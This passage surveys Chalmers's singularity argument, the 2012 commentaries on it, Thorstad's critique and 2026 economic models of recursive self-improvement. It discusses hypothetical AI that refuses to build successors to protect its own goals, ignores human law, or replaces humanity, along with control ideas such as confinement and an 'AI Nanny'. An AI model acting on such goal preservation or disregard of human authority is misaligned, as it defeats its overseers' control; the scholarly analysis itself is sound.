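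Chalmers wanted to make the argument more rigorous and bring it to academic philosophers and scientists. He did not claim that his main themes were new. His numbered premises would show opponents exactly what they had to deny. He wrote that he would not try to give "knockdown arguments".

### The three premises

Chalmers used *AI* for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

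1. *Equivalence.* There will be AI before long.
2. *Extension.* If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. *Amplification.* If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ before too long. Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters".

Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His claim was therefore weaker than that of Vinge or the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level machines or better by about 2030. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He may have been more cautious in his talks. Richard Brown's *The Singularity and Simulation* describes a talk Chalmers gave at the City University of New York, and in the comments Brown recalled Chalmers suggesting that AI might arrive within 3,000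 years.

A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a decision not to. Chalmers avoided defining it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because his prediction would then be impossible to disprove. If people or machines turn out to lack the ability to build something more intelligent, the argument fails, because inability doesn't count as a defeater.

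Chalmers admitted that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the means to use it is blurry. A shortage of energy or money might fall on either side. He thought this didn't matter much for his purposes, but it matters to anyone testing the argument. If progress stopped because each new machine cost ten times as much as the last, a critic could say the third premise was false, while a defender could say a defeater had occurred.

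### Emulation, evolution and better methods

Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is about brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argued that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. The emulation would behave much like a person, so he concluded that it would be AI.

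To support the second step, Chalmers claimed that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. That would show only that emulation is possible. He based the claim that people will achieve it within centuries on the general progress of biology and computing, and gave no calculation.

J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had argued, for different reasons, that ordinary computation could not match human thought. Chalmers answered that an AI does not have to be an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believed, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

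Chalmers measured intelligence entirely by behaviour, which let him set aside the argument by John Searle and Ned Block that a perfect imitation of a brain might still have no mind. A machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The remaining objection was that something non-physical directs human behaviour and that nobody could copy it. Chalmers, who was sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, saw little evidence for this claim but did not consider the matter settled.

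His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Because an opponent might reply that evolution needed enormous luck, Chalmers restated the premise to say that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the assumption explicit, but it doesn't show how much luck was involved. Our existence doesn't show it either, because everyone who asks the question belongs to a species for which evolution succeeded.

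Chalmers also conceded that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that earlier researchers often had reasonable grounds for their failed optimistic predictions. He quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who said that a year spent in AI was enough to make one believe in God.

For the extension premise, Chalmers introduced the *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because making an already accurate emulation more accurate will not make it more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, since engineers have improved almost every program ever written. Even if emulation came first,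 researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, modify them, or study them to find an extendible method.

Chalmers thought that only one step here was open to doubt, the claim that an extendible method will produce AI. He said the rest followed from the definition. It doesn't quite follow, because AI only has to equal an average human, while AI+ has to beat the most intelligent one. A method might be easy to improve a little and still stall between the two. Chalmers mentioned the possibility that humans sit at a peak with no easy path upwards, but found it implausible.

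Brown raised another difficulty after the City University talk. If we are living in a computer simulation, we are AI ourselves, and by the second premise AI+ should already exist. AI+ doesn't exist, so perhaps we are not in a simulation. Chalmers answered that "soon after" in the premise would refer to time in the simulators' world, where all of human history might take a few seconds.

### The proportionality thesis

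The amplification premise is Good's argument, but Chalmers was more exact about the size of the steps. He labelled the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator, human or machine, as AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is δ. AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. By definition, each machine in the series exceeds its creator by at least δ, so the series will reach AI++ if it continues long enough.

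The fixed δ rules out a series in which the machines keep improving by ever-smaller amounts, which Good's wording allowed. To argue that such a series can be built, Chalmers relied on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, so by the thesis it can design something at least δ better than the best that AI₀ could design. Since AI₀ made AI₁, that best is at least as good as AI₁, and AI₁ can therefore make a machine that exceeds AI₁ itself by at least δ. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to every later one.

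Whether the thesis is true depends partly on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted the argument to scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence, though he did not supply one. He also suggested treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

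Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural threat to the thesis. In his example, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. He did not calculate the cumulative effects. A steady gain of 10% per generation would produce a hundredfold rise in 49 generations (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107). If the gains halved each time, the total rise would never exceed about 21% (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21).

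Returns can also diminish more slowly. If the gain in generation *n* is 10% divided by *n*, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The total gain has no ceiling, but a hundredfold rise takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

| Generation | Steady gain of 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain of 10% ÷ *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
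| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| Reaches 100 | generation 49 | never | about generation 6 × 10¹⁹ |

All three series start with the same 10% gain, so one successful round of self-improvement would not show which one the machines were following. At one generation a year, the steady case takes about half a century, which is only just fast enough to count as "within decades". Chalmers expected later generations to come more quickly, because AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

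Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. This makes the thesis easier to believe, but nobody had identified such a system. Chalmers later called the thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the 2012 commentators had focused on it.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

Some psychologists and philosophers deny that intelligence is a single thing, or doubt that a measure designed for people would apply to machines. Chalmers restated the argument so that it would hold even if they were right, by replacing intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is an ability that helps create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming skill. H is an ability that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. G′ is the capacity to create systems with G.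 If the best programming system a person can create has a skill of 110, that person's G′ is 110.

G is *self-amplifying*, starting from us, on two conditions. We must be able to create systems with more G than we have. And among the systems that come after us, any increase in G must bring at least as large a proportional increase in G′:

if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a) ÷ G′(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b)

Suppose our programming skill (G) is 100 and the best system we can build has a skill (G′) of 110. That system has 1.1 times our skill, so it can build one with at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. It does so, the new system can build one with at least 133.1, and G rises without limit.

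The link between G and H can be much weaker. For any level of H, there must be some level of G high enough to guarantee it. If this condition holds, H will explode along with G.

Chalmers did not think the link between G and H was obvious for every ability H. The link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. But good designers might be able to create happy systems without being happy themselves, so he allowed G to be linked to H′, the capacity to create systems with H. If the designers chose to use that capacity, happiness could still explode among the systems they built.

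This version answers people who reject the idea of general intelligence, and it is useful because anyone predicting an explosion must specify which ability will explode. It does not make the proportionality thesis more likely, because the thesis is now part of the definition of "self-amplifying". One still has to show that programming skill, or any other ability, fits that definition.

Robin Hanson raised a good objection to it in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, an April 2010 blog post replying to the draft. He wrote that the ability to make almost anything depends on the price of inputs, and therefore on the whole world economy. G′ is supposed to be a property of one system, but a brilliant programmer with no access to chips or electricity will not build much. A machine could double its skill and hardly increase its capacity to build successors, because it would still have to wait for a chip factory.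 On Hanson's view, the "system" that improves itself would have to be the economy as a whole.

### What might prevent an explosion

The formal version suggests three ways an explosion might fail to happen. With *structural obstacles*, no interesting ability amplifies itself. With *correlation obstacles*, one ability does, but the abilities people care about do not increase with it. *Manifestation obstacles*, the defeaters, leave the abilities in place but unused.

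Chalmers considered three structural obstacles to an intelligence explosion. One was that humans might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, but he thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit. Another was that people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, but he thought his arguments for the first two premises made this unlikely.

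Chalmers argued against diminishing returns by pointing out that small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design. He gave the example of Alan Turing and an average human, who designed "a computer and nothing of importance" respectively. This is weak support for the thesis, which is about designers who make better designers. Turing's work on computers shows that a somewhat better mind may produce a much better machine, but the machine he designed was not a better designer than he was, and there was no example of one that was.

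He added that even if intelligence levelled off, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects. He also doubted that designers would easily get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse, because they can see a promising design some distance away and jump straight to it, which he called "hill-leaping".

Chalmers was less definite about how strongly different abilities are correlated. He called this an open question, but suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make an intelligence explosion interesting.

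Chalmers considered manifestation obstacles the most serious, and divided them into situational and motivational defeaters. The situational defeaters include a world war, a nanotechnology accident, a disaster caused by the machines themselves, and a shortage of resources. Most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of energy or materials, but he expected the energy supply to last for many generations of AI+, which might also find new sources.

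A motivational defeater is a lack of will to build the next system, or a will to prevent it. Chalmers thought this was the most likely kind of defeater. As the event came closer, most people might not want to create AI+, and governments might use legal, financial or military means to stop it. The AI+ systems might also refuse to create successors, either because their makers had designed them to refuse or because they saw that successors were not in their interests. Omohundro's account of how systems protect their goals suggests that a machine would have the same reason to hesitate as people do if it could not be sure its successor would share its goals.

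Chalmers gave little positive evidence that any of this would happen. He based his judgement mainly on finding the other obstacles weaker, and one of his footnotes counts against it. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not prevent research on AI+, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. He also noted that a single AI+ that strongly valued creating successors might be enough if it was the first, but if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to stop it. He concluded that it was "far from obvious" that there would be defeaters, and that people should take the possibility of a singularity very seriously.

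### Whose values the machines would have

Chalmers left open whether an intelligence explosion would be good. He distinguished what is good for a person and those they care about from what is good from a neutral standpoint. Replacing humanity with machines would plausibly be bad for humans, but someone who thinks the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity might call the result good overall.

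Chalmers asked how people should design the first systems to make a good outcome more likely. They could build machines without goals of their own, which would only answer questions or carry out set tasks. He thought this might be a useful first step but would not last, since sooner or later somebody would make a machine with goals, if only by emulating a brain.

He preferred *human-based* AI, meaning enhanced or emulated human brains, if people could develop it first. Such systems would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from, which are imperfect in ways people understand. But an emulation that wants to preserve itself might care more about other emulations than about biological humans, and its owners might alter its values after creating it. Chalmers also hoped that enhancement or emulation would eventually let people join the superintelligent systems. He spent much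 of the rest of the article on whether an emulated person would be conscious and would still be the same person.

Researchers might well succeed with some other kind of AI first. In that case, Chalmers wrote, it makes sense for the machine to value human survival, obedience to human commands, and much of what people value, such as peace and justice. There are two ways to give it human values, and both are risky. If its goal is that human values be fulfilled, it might change people's values to ones that are easier to fulfil. If it instead values the same things as people do, it might compete with them for those things.

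Designers who write a program directly might be able to specify its goals. If they use learning or artificial evolution, they can only reward or select certain behaviour and hope that the right values result. Evolution worried Chalmers most, because systems that evolved by reproducing successfully are not especially likely to give way to another species. Good values might also get lost between generations of machines. In an emergency, for example, a machine might have to create a powerful successor too quickly to get its values right.

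Chalmers expected disaster if a powerful AI+ had the wrong values, even if those values were not hostile. If a system "values scientific progress but is neutral on human existence", he wrote, people cannot expect to survive in the long run. He thought a system that valued all conscious or intelligent life equally might not be safe either. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in 2008. Chalmers did little to explain why neutrality would be fatal, but Omohundro's argument about resources provides an explanation.

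Hanson thought this was an unhealthy obsession with values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he argued that people already live in peace with foreigners whose values differ from theirs, through trade, contracts, law and treaties. He listed three reasons to fear such foreigners: an inherited fear of strangers, the prospect of richer people outbidding one's descendants, and war or theft. Only the first depends mainly on differing values, and he considered it outdated. He did not claim that robots would be harmless. He wanted people to work on shared institutions, so that robots would keep the peace with humans through the same laws they used among themselves.

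In a footnote replying to an earlier post by Hanson, Chalmers argued that a much more powerful AI with different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Hanson's proposal is strongest if many machines have similar power, because each would then need the law to protect it from the others. It offers much less if one system is so far ahead that it needs no protection.

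Chalmers regarded Yudkowsky's hope for machines with provably good values as an ideal, and thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to meet it. He suggested that designers might give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. This aversion would be a deliberate motivational defeater, which the designers would remove when they were ready. He called the method "very far from foolproof". He also proposed keeping early systems in virtual worlds, an idea that became part of the later debate on confinement.

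All of this assumes that a machine can have any values its designers manage to give it, however intelligent it becomes. Chalmers connected this assumption with an old dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. According to *Kant and Hume on Morality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume called reason a "slave to the passions" and based morality on human nature, mainly on our emotional responses to others' behavior, while Kant based it on the rational nature shared by all possible finite rational beings. If Hume was right, a machine without human emotions could be perfectly rational and care nothing for people, but if Kant was right, a rational machine would have the same reason to be moral as a rational human.

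On Kant's view, designers would find it harder to fix the values of later machines, which might reject their predecessors' values as irrational. But Chalmers wrote that if more intelligent machines are also more rational, and more rational machines more moral, an intelligence explosion would bring "a morality explosion along with it", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

Chalmers listed several ways an intelligence explosion might fail to produce a morality explosion. Intelligence might increase without rationality, or Kant's kind of rationality might already include morality, so that a machine could be brilliant at science and engineering without being rational in Kant's sense. Chalmers had also allowed, in his discussion of value, that replacing humans with more complex beings might be good from a neutral standpoint. A supremely moral machine that accepted this view might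 replace humans, so even a morality explosion would not guarantee that people survive.

Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view that goals are separate from reasoning, but said he could not be certain. Designers can certainly build some systems that way, but he did not think it obvious that every AI would work like that, or that people do. Bostrom developed Hume's view further in 2012 with his orthogonality thesis, which he formulated so that it would not depend on Hume's theory of motivation.

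## 2012: twenty-six replies to Chalmers and his answer

Chalmers numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected his conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed 26 commentaries on his article, along with his reply, in which he called the plan "partially successful". Of the seven commentators who rejected the singularity outright, only three discussed his arguments in detail.

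### The two special issues

After Chalmers gave a plenary talk at the 2010 Tucson conference on consciousness, he and Awret agreed to collect comments from philosophers, AI researchers, science-fiction writers, biologists and others. Awret received enough invited and submitted pieces for two issues. The first has fourteen commentaries, and Awret's introduction lists ten more for the second, which also included pieces by the philosophers Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart. The commentary by the psychologist Susan Blackmore is four pages long, and the one by the philosopher Barry Dainton is 44.

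There were 28 authors, because two of the commentaries had two authors each. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among them. The rest included an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist and a psychiatrist. Carl Shulman was the only one from the Singularity Institute. Chalmers sorted the articles roughly by attitude:

| Attitude to the singularity | Articles | Authors |
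|---|---|---|
| Wholehearted support | about 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Sympathetic | about 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Steinhart, Shulman and Bostrom, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholehearted scepticism | about 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

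This accounts for 25 of the 26 replies. Chalmers did not classify Richard Brown's, which was about consciousness. The tally is a poor guide to expert opinion because Awret invited some of the authors and the others chose to write.

Danger was a minor theme in the replies. By Chalmers's count, about twelve articles dealt mainly with whether a singularity or AI would happen, and six with consciousness or personal identity. Only three, by Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson and Roman Yampolskiy, concentrated on how people should handle a singularity.

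The journal printed a faulty draft of Drew McDermott's commentary because of a misunderstanding between him and the editors, and he put a corrected version on his Yale web page. This production error isn't evidence about the refereeing, but readers questioned the refereeing after the physicist Frank Tipler's article appeared.

Tipler argued that physics makes a singularity inevitable. He claimed that a universe that expanded forever would contradict quantum mechanics, so the universe must collapse, and that it can collapse without violating the laws of physics only if intelligent beings steer it. Carbon-based life could not survive the heat, he said, so these beings must be artificial. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the argument but expected most physicists to question several steps. He added that a machine of human intelligence or less might be able to steer the collapse,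 so even if the physics were right, the argument might not require an intelligence explosion.

### Doubts about the first machine

Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn each thought that human intelligence depends on something a machine would lack. According to Chalmers, Greenfield stressed understanding, Heylighen embodiment and Nunn culture. Greenfield, a neuroscientist, pointed out that neurons change as the brain adapts, and she thought that replacing them one at a time with artificial parts made sense as a thought experiment but not in reality. Heylighen held that the brain is inseparable from its surroundings.

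Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. A critic who thinks intelligence is understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout, and the premises remain as plausible as before. If bodies and culture matter, he argued, engineers can give the machine a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. The changes in neurons that Greenfield raised would mean a simulation needs more detail, but would not make it impossible.

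These are good answers to the claim that machines cannot be intelligent, but they do less to show that an intelligence explosion would be fast. A machine that has to learn by acting in the physical world and dealing with people cannot learn a million times faster than people do. If every new generation of machines has to learn this way, the time it takes will limit the pace of the explosion.

Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher and cultural theorist, thought that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that people would more than likely be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed a second century for any remaining structure and a third for the body and its environment, and called these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Allowing three centuries makes the premise much easier to defend, but it also makes the conclusion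 much less urgent.

Igor Aleksander argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain without understanding it, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might take quite different routes from human intelligence. Developments since 2012 favour Chalmers, because engineers have built very capable learning systems without a complete theory of the human mind.

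Shulman and Bostrom, who were sympathetic to Chalmers, examined whether his argument from evolution still holds given that only species in which evolution produced intelligence can consider it. This is an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

They offered two ways around it. One is the *self-indication assumption*, the rule that a person should weight each hypothesis by how many observers like them it predicts. Suppose that intelligence evolves on 1,000 planets if it is easy to evolve and on one if it is hard, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The rule makes the easy hypothesis 1,000 times as likely as the hard one. Without the rule, the odds may stay even, because both hypotheses predict that some observers will exist. Philosophers dispute the rule because it favours universes with more observers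 even before any astronomical evidence is considered.

Their other evidence came from animals that evolved intelligence separately from us, such as octopuses. We would be here to ask the question even if octopuses had never become clever, so the selection effect does not explain their cleverness. But octopuses are evidence only about the steps they have taken, and the step from their abilities to ours might still be the improbable one.

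Awret summarised their conclusion as saying that human-level intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on an Earth-like planet. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic, but he decided to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and rely mainly on brain emulation. This was his largest concession in the reply.

### Doubts about the later machines

Bringsjord's objection came from the theory of computation. An ordinary computer, however fast, can solve only problems that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, can solve. A hypothetical super-Turing machine could solve others, such as deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a super-Turing machine, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also argued that people belong to the super-Turing class, so ordinary AI cannot even equal them.

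Chalmers pointed out that intelligence varies enormously within a single computational class. If people are in the ordinary class, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think that Einstein was near the top. Chalmers added that a machine able to manipulate physical processes that go beyond ordinary computation might use them to build a super-Turing machine. If people do belong to the higher class, some natural process must put them there, and engineers might be able to use the same process. Chalmers had the stronger argument, because he had defined AI++ by comparison with people and mice and had never claimed that it could solve uncomputable problems.

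McDermott objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his fixed minimum step, δ, ruled out such a series by definition. The reply is correct but does not remove the difficulty, because McDermott could have objected instead that people will be unable to build a series that fits the definition.

McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI is extendible without limit. He relied on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems with easily checked answers, such as many scheduling problems, have no efficient general solution. He required an extendible method to keep producing programs that could efficiently solve every such problem up to ever larger sizes. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon answered that an intelligence explosion needs only a program that improves until it vastly outperforms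 people, who cannot solve all those problems either. Muehlhauser said McDermott agreed with them.

Chalmers answered that he had used extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, which might take a small extension. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to discover new methods. To illustrate how speed and numbers might make up for a ceiling on intelligence, he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.

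At the million-fold speed that Yudkowsky thought physics would permit, five years of thinking would take a little over two and a half minutes. But the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and faster thinkers would still have had to wait for people to build the plants.

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who supported the singularity, asked how speed differs from intelligence. If a virtual world ran faster and faster, its inhabitants might notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. Outsiders might also miss the singularity, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Chalmers agreed that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and stipulating which of the two counts as a gain in intelligence. He also thought that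 people inside would probably notice, because better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast.

Hanson accepted all three premises but thought the conclusion too weak to matter. He argued that average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and that the economy and culture were growing too, so intelligence would eventually reach AI++ levels even if no machine designed its successor. Chalmers answered that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years. That would be enough for AI+, but far less than the gap between a person and a mouse that AI++ requires.

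Chalmers gave less attention to Hanson's point about the economy, which concerned what whole societies can do. An economy that doubled every 20 years would grow more than 32,000-fold in three centuries. Nobody knows how much economic growth would match the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a person, so the two men had no common scale for settling the matter.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz used Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if civilisations commonly reach superintelligence, they will create many simulated minds, and we are probably among them. Prinz suggested that our creators would destroy us before we reached AI++ and became a threat to them. Chalmers replied that they would probably run millions of simulations unwatched and collect the statistics at the end, which would make the simulations much less dangerous to their makers. Destruction by our creators would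 also be one of Chalmers's defeaters, so his conditional conclusion would survive even if Prinz was right.

### Nannies, contracts and other priorities

Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would prevent anyone from creating further AI+, either forever or until people understood how to do so safely. Chalmers took the idea seriously but doubted that a nanny would come first. He argued that it must do everything an ordinary AI of the same intelligence does and also do its job reliably, so it will take longer to build. By the time it is ready, somebody else may have an ordinary system a level above it. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that countries could coordinate one, and a single breakaway project could ruin it.

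Hanson compared the conflict between people and machines to the conflict between old and young, which older generations handle with contracts that pay younger people for certain loyalties. Chalmers repeated his doubt that a far more powerful machine would respect human law, and added that people might have too little to offer it. He cited what happened when invaders met indigenous societies. He concluded that even if Hanson's method could work, it would depend on machines with suitable values.

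McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people should worry about other things. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if the chance of a singularity within a century is even 1%, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave millions free to think about the environment.

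### The thesis that the commentators left alone

Chalmers believed his argument, and perhaps the singularity itself, might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better designers. He called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the thesis.

The complaint fairly describes the 26 articles, but two commentators came close. McDermott's shrinking series would result if the thesis failed. According to Awret, Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which denies the thesis directly. Chalmers answered Aleksander's points about timing and self-knowledge but not this one.

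In his reply, Chalmers's best test of the thesis was a parody that a teacher suggested to him after a talk at Berkeley. In the parody, people train a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept it. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits the process. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different. One possible reason is that a designer can change the machine's "brain", while a teacher has to work with the one the pupil already has.

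### Thorstad's criticism

More than a decade later, the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, gave the growth assumption the attention Chalmers had wanted. Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sensible concept and that machines may approach the human level. But he argued that no one had given good enough reasons to expect machine intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude.

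Fast growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad also compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, so the industry had to spend far more on research.

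Bottlenecks are another of his reasons for doubt. If engineers cannot speed up the part of an algorithm that takes a tenth of its running time, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast, however much they speed up the rest.

Thorstad then objected that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average human is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that the thesis held then but deny that it will hold through many generations of machines.

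Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power is less secure. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in 50 years, and it would be odd to call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He noted that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But each 400 points on the usual chess scale multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had raised this problem of scale, and neither he nor Thorstad solved it.

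### Why harder ideas might not prevent acceleration

Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder does not settle the question, because the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model that makes the comparison exact. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. One common form of the model is:

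growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, growth slows, as Thorstad expects. If AI systems do all the research, and doubling *A* also doubles the research labour *L* they supply, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). It then increases whenever λ is greater than β, even though each new idea is harder to find than the last.

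Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author replied to Thorstad and other sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They argued that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong version and much easier to defend. They also defended the strong version with a new mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning.

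On the forum where the co-author announced the paper, a reader disputed the assumption that more computing power means proportionately more AI researchers, arguing that copies of one system would share the same ideas and blind spots. The co-author replied that ten copies of a brilliant engineer might well outperform ten new recruits, since a company hires the best people first and later recruits tend to be weaker. The critic accepted this for a few copies but expected a company made up entirely of copies to suffer from groupthink.

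A reader also corrected the 90% range for an estimate of the ratio λ ÷ β in linear programming, a much-studied kind of optimisation problem. The range should have been 0.82 to 2.42. In the simple model, growth accelerates when the ratio is above 1, so the corrected range is consistent with growth accelerating or not.

### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that AI does all the research. They use *elasticities*: the elasticity of an output is the percentage by which it changes when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms can affect further progress directly, by making the next improvement harder or easier to find. They also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems can help with the research. Progress sustains its own acceleration, with human labour and computing power held fixed, if the two effects add up to more than 1:

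(direct effect of *A* on the rate of improvement) + (effect of *A* on capability × effect of capability on the rate of improvement) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up improvement by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth slows. If the 0.5% figure rises to 0.9%, the total becomes 1.12 and growth accelerates. The next table shows how a quantity that starts out growing by 10% a year would grow under different totals, if each total stayed constant.

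| Total elasticity | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a hundredfold | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 years | 180 years | keeps growing, ever more slowly in percentage terms |
| 1 | 23 years | 46 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 14 years | 18 years | infinite after 20 years |

Exact proportionality, as in Chalmers's example of a steady 10% gain, corresponds to the middle row. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a total above 1 would eventually have to fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect the elasticities to change, for example if research runs short of data, computing power for experiments, or people to do the parts that AI cannot.

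They tentatively estimated where AI stood in 2026, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the actual gain had been about 9% a point since the first coding agents, which are programs that write and edit software by themselves. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, less than the fourfold gain the threshold requires.

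So the feedback seems to have been too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues found ample evidence that it was getting stronger. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the co-authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

More direct evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a set standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, contestants had cut the training time 33-fold in 82 steps. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to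 $10,000 each for computing, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easier improvements, but later generations of self-improving machines would face the same difficulty.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several observers had remarked that AI could contribute to research by itself but was taking only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a large early gain is a poor guide to later ones, because the robot may clear the lower branches quickly and then help little.

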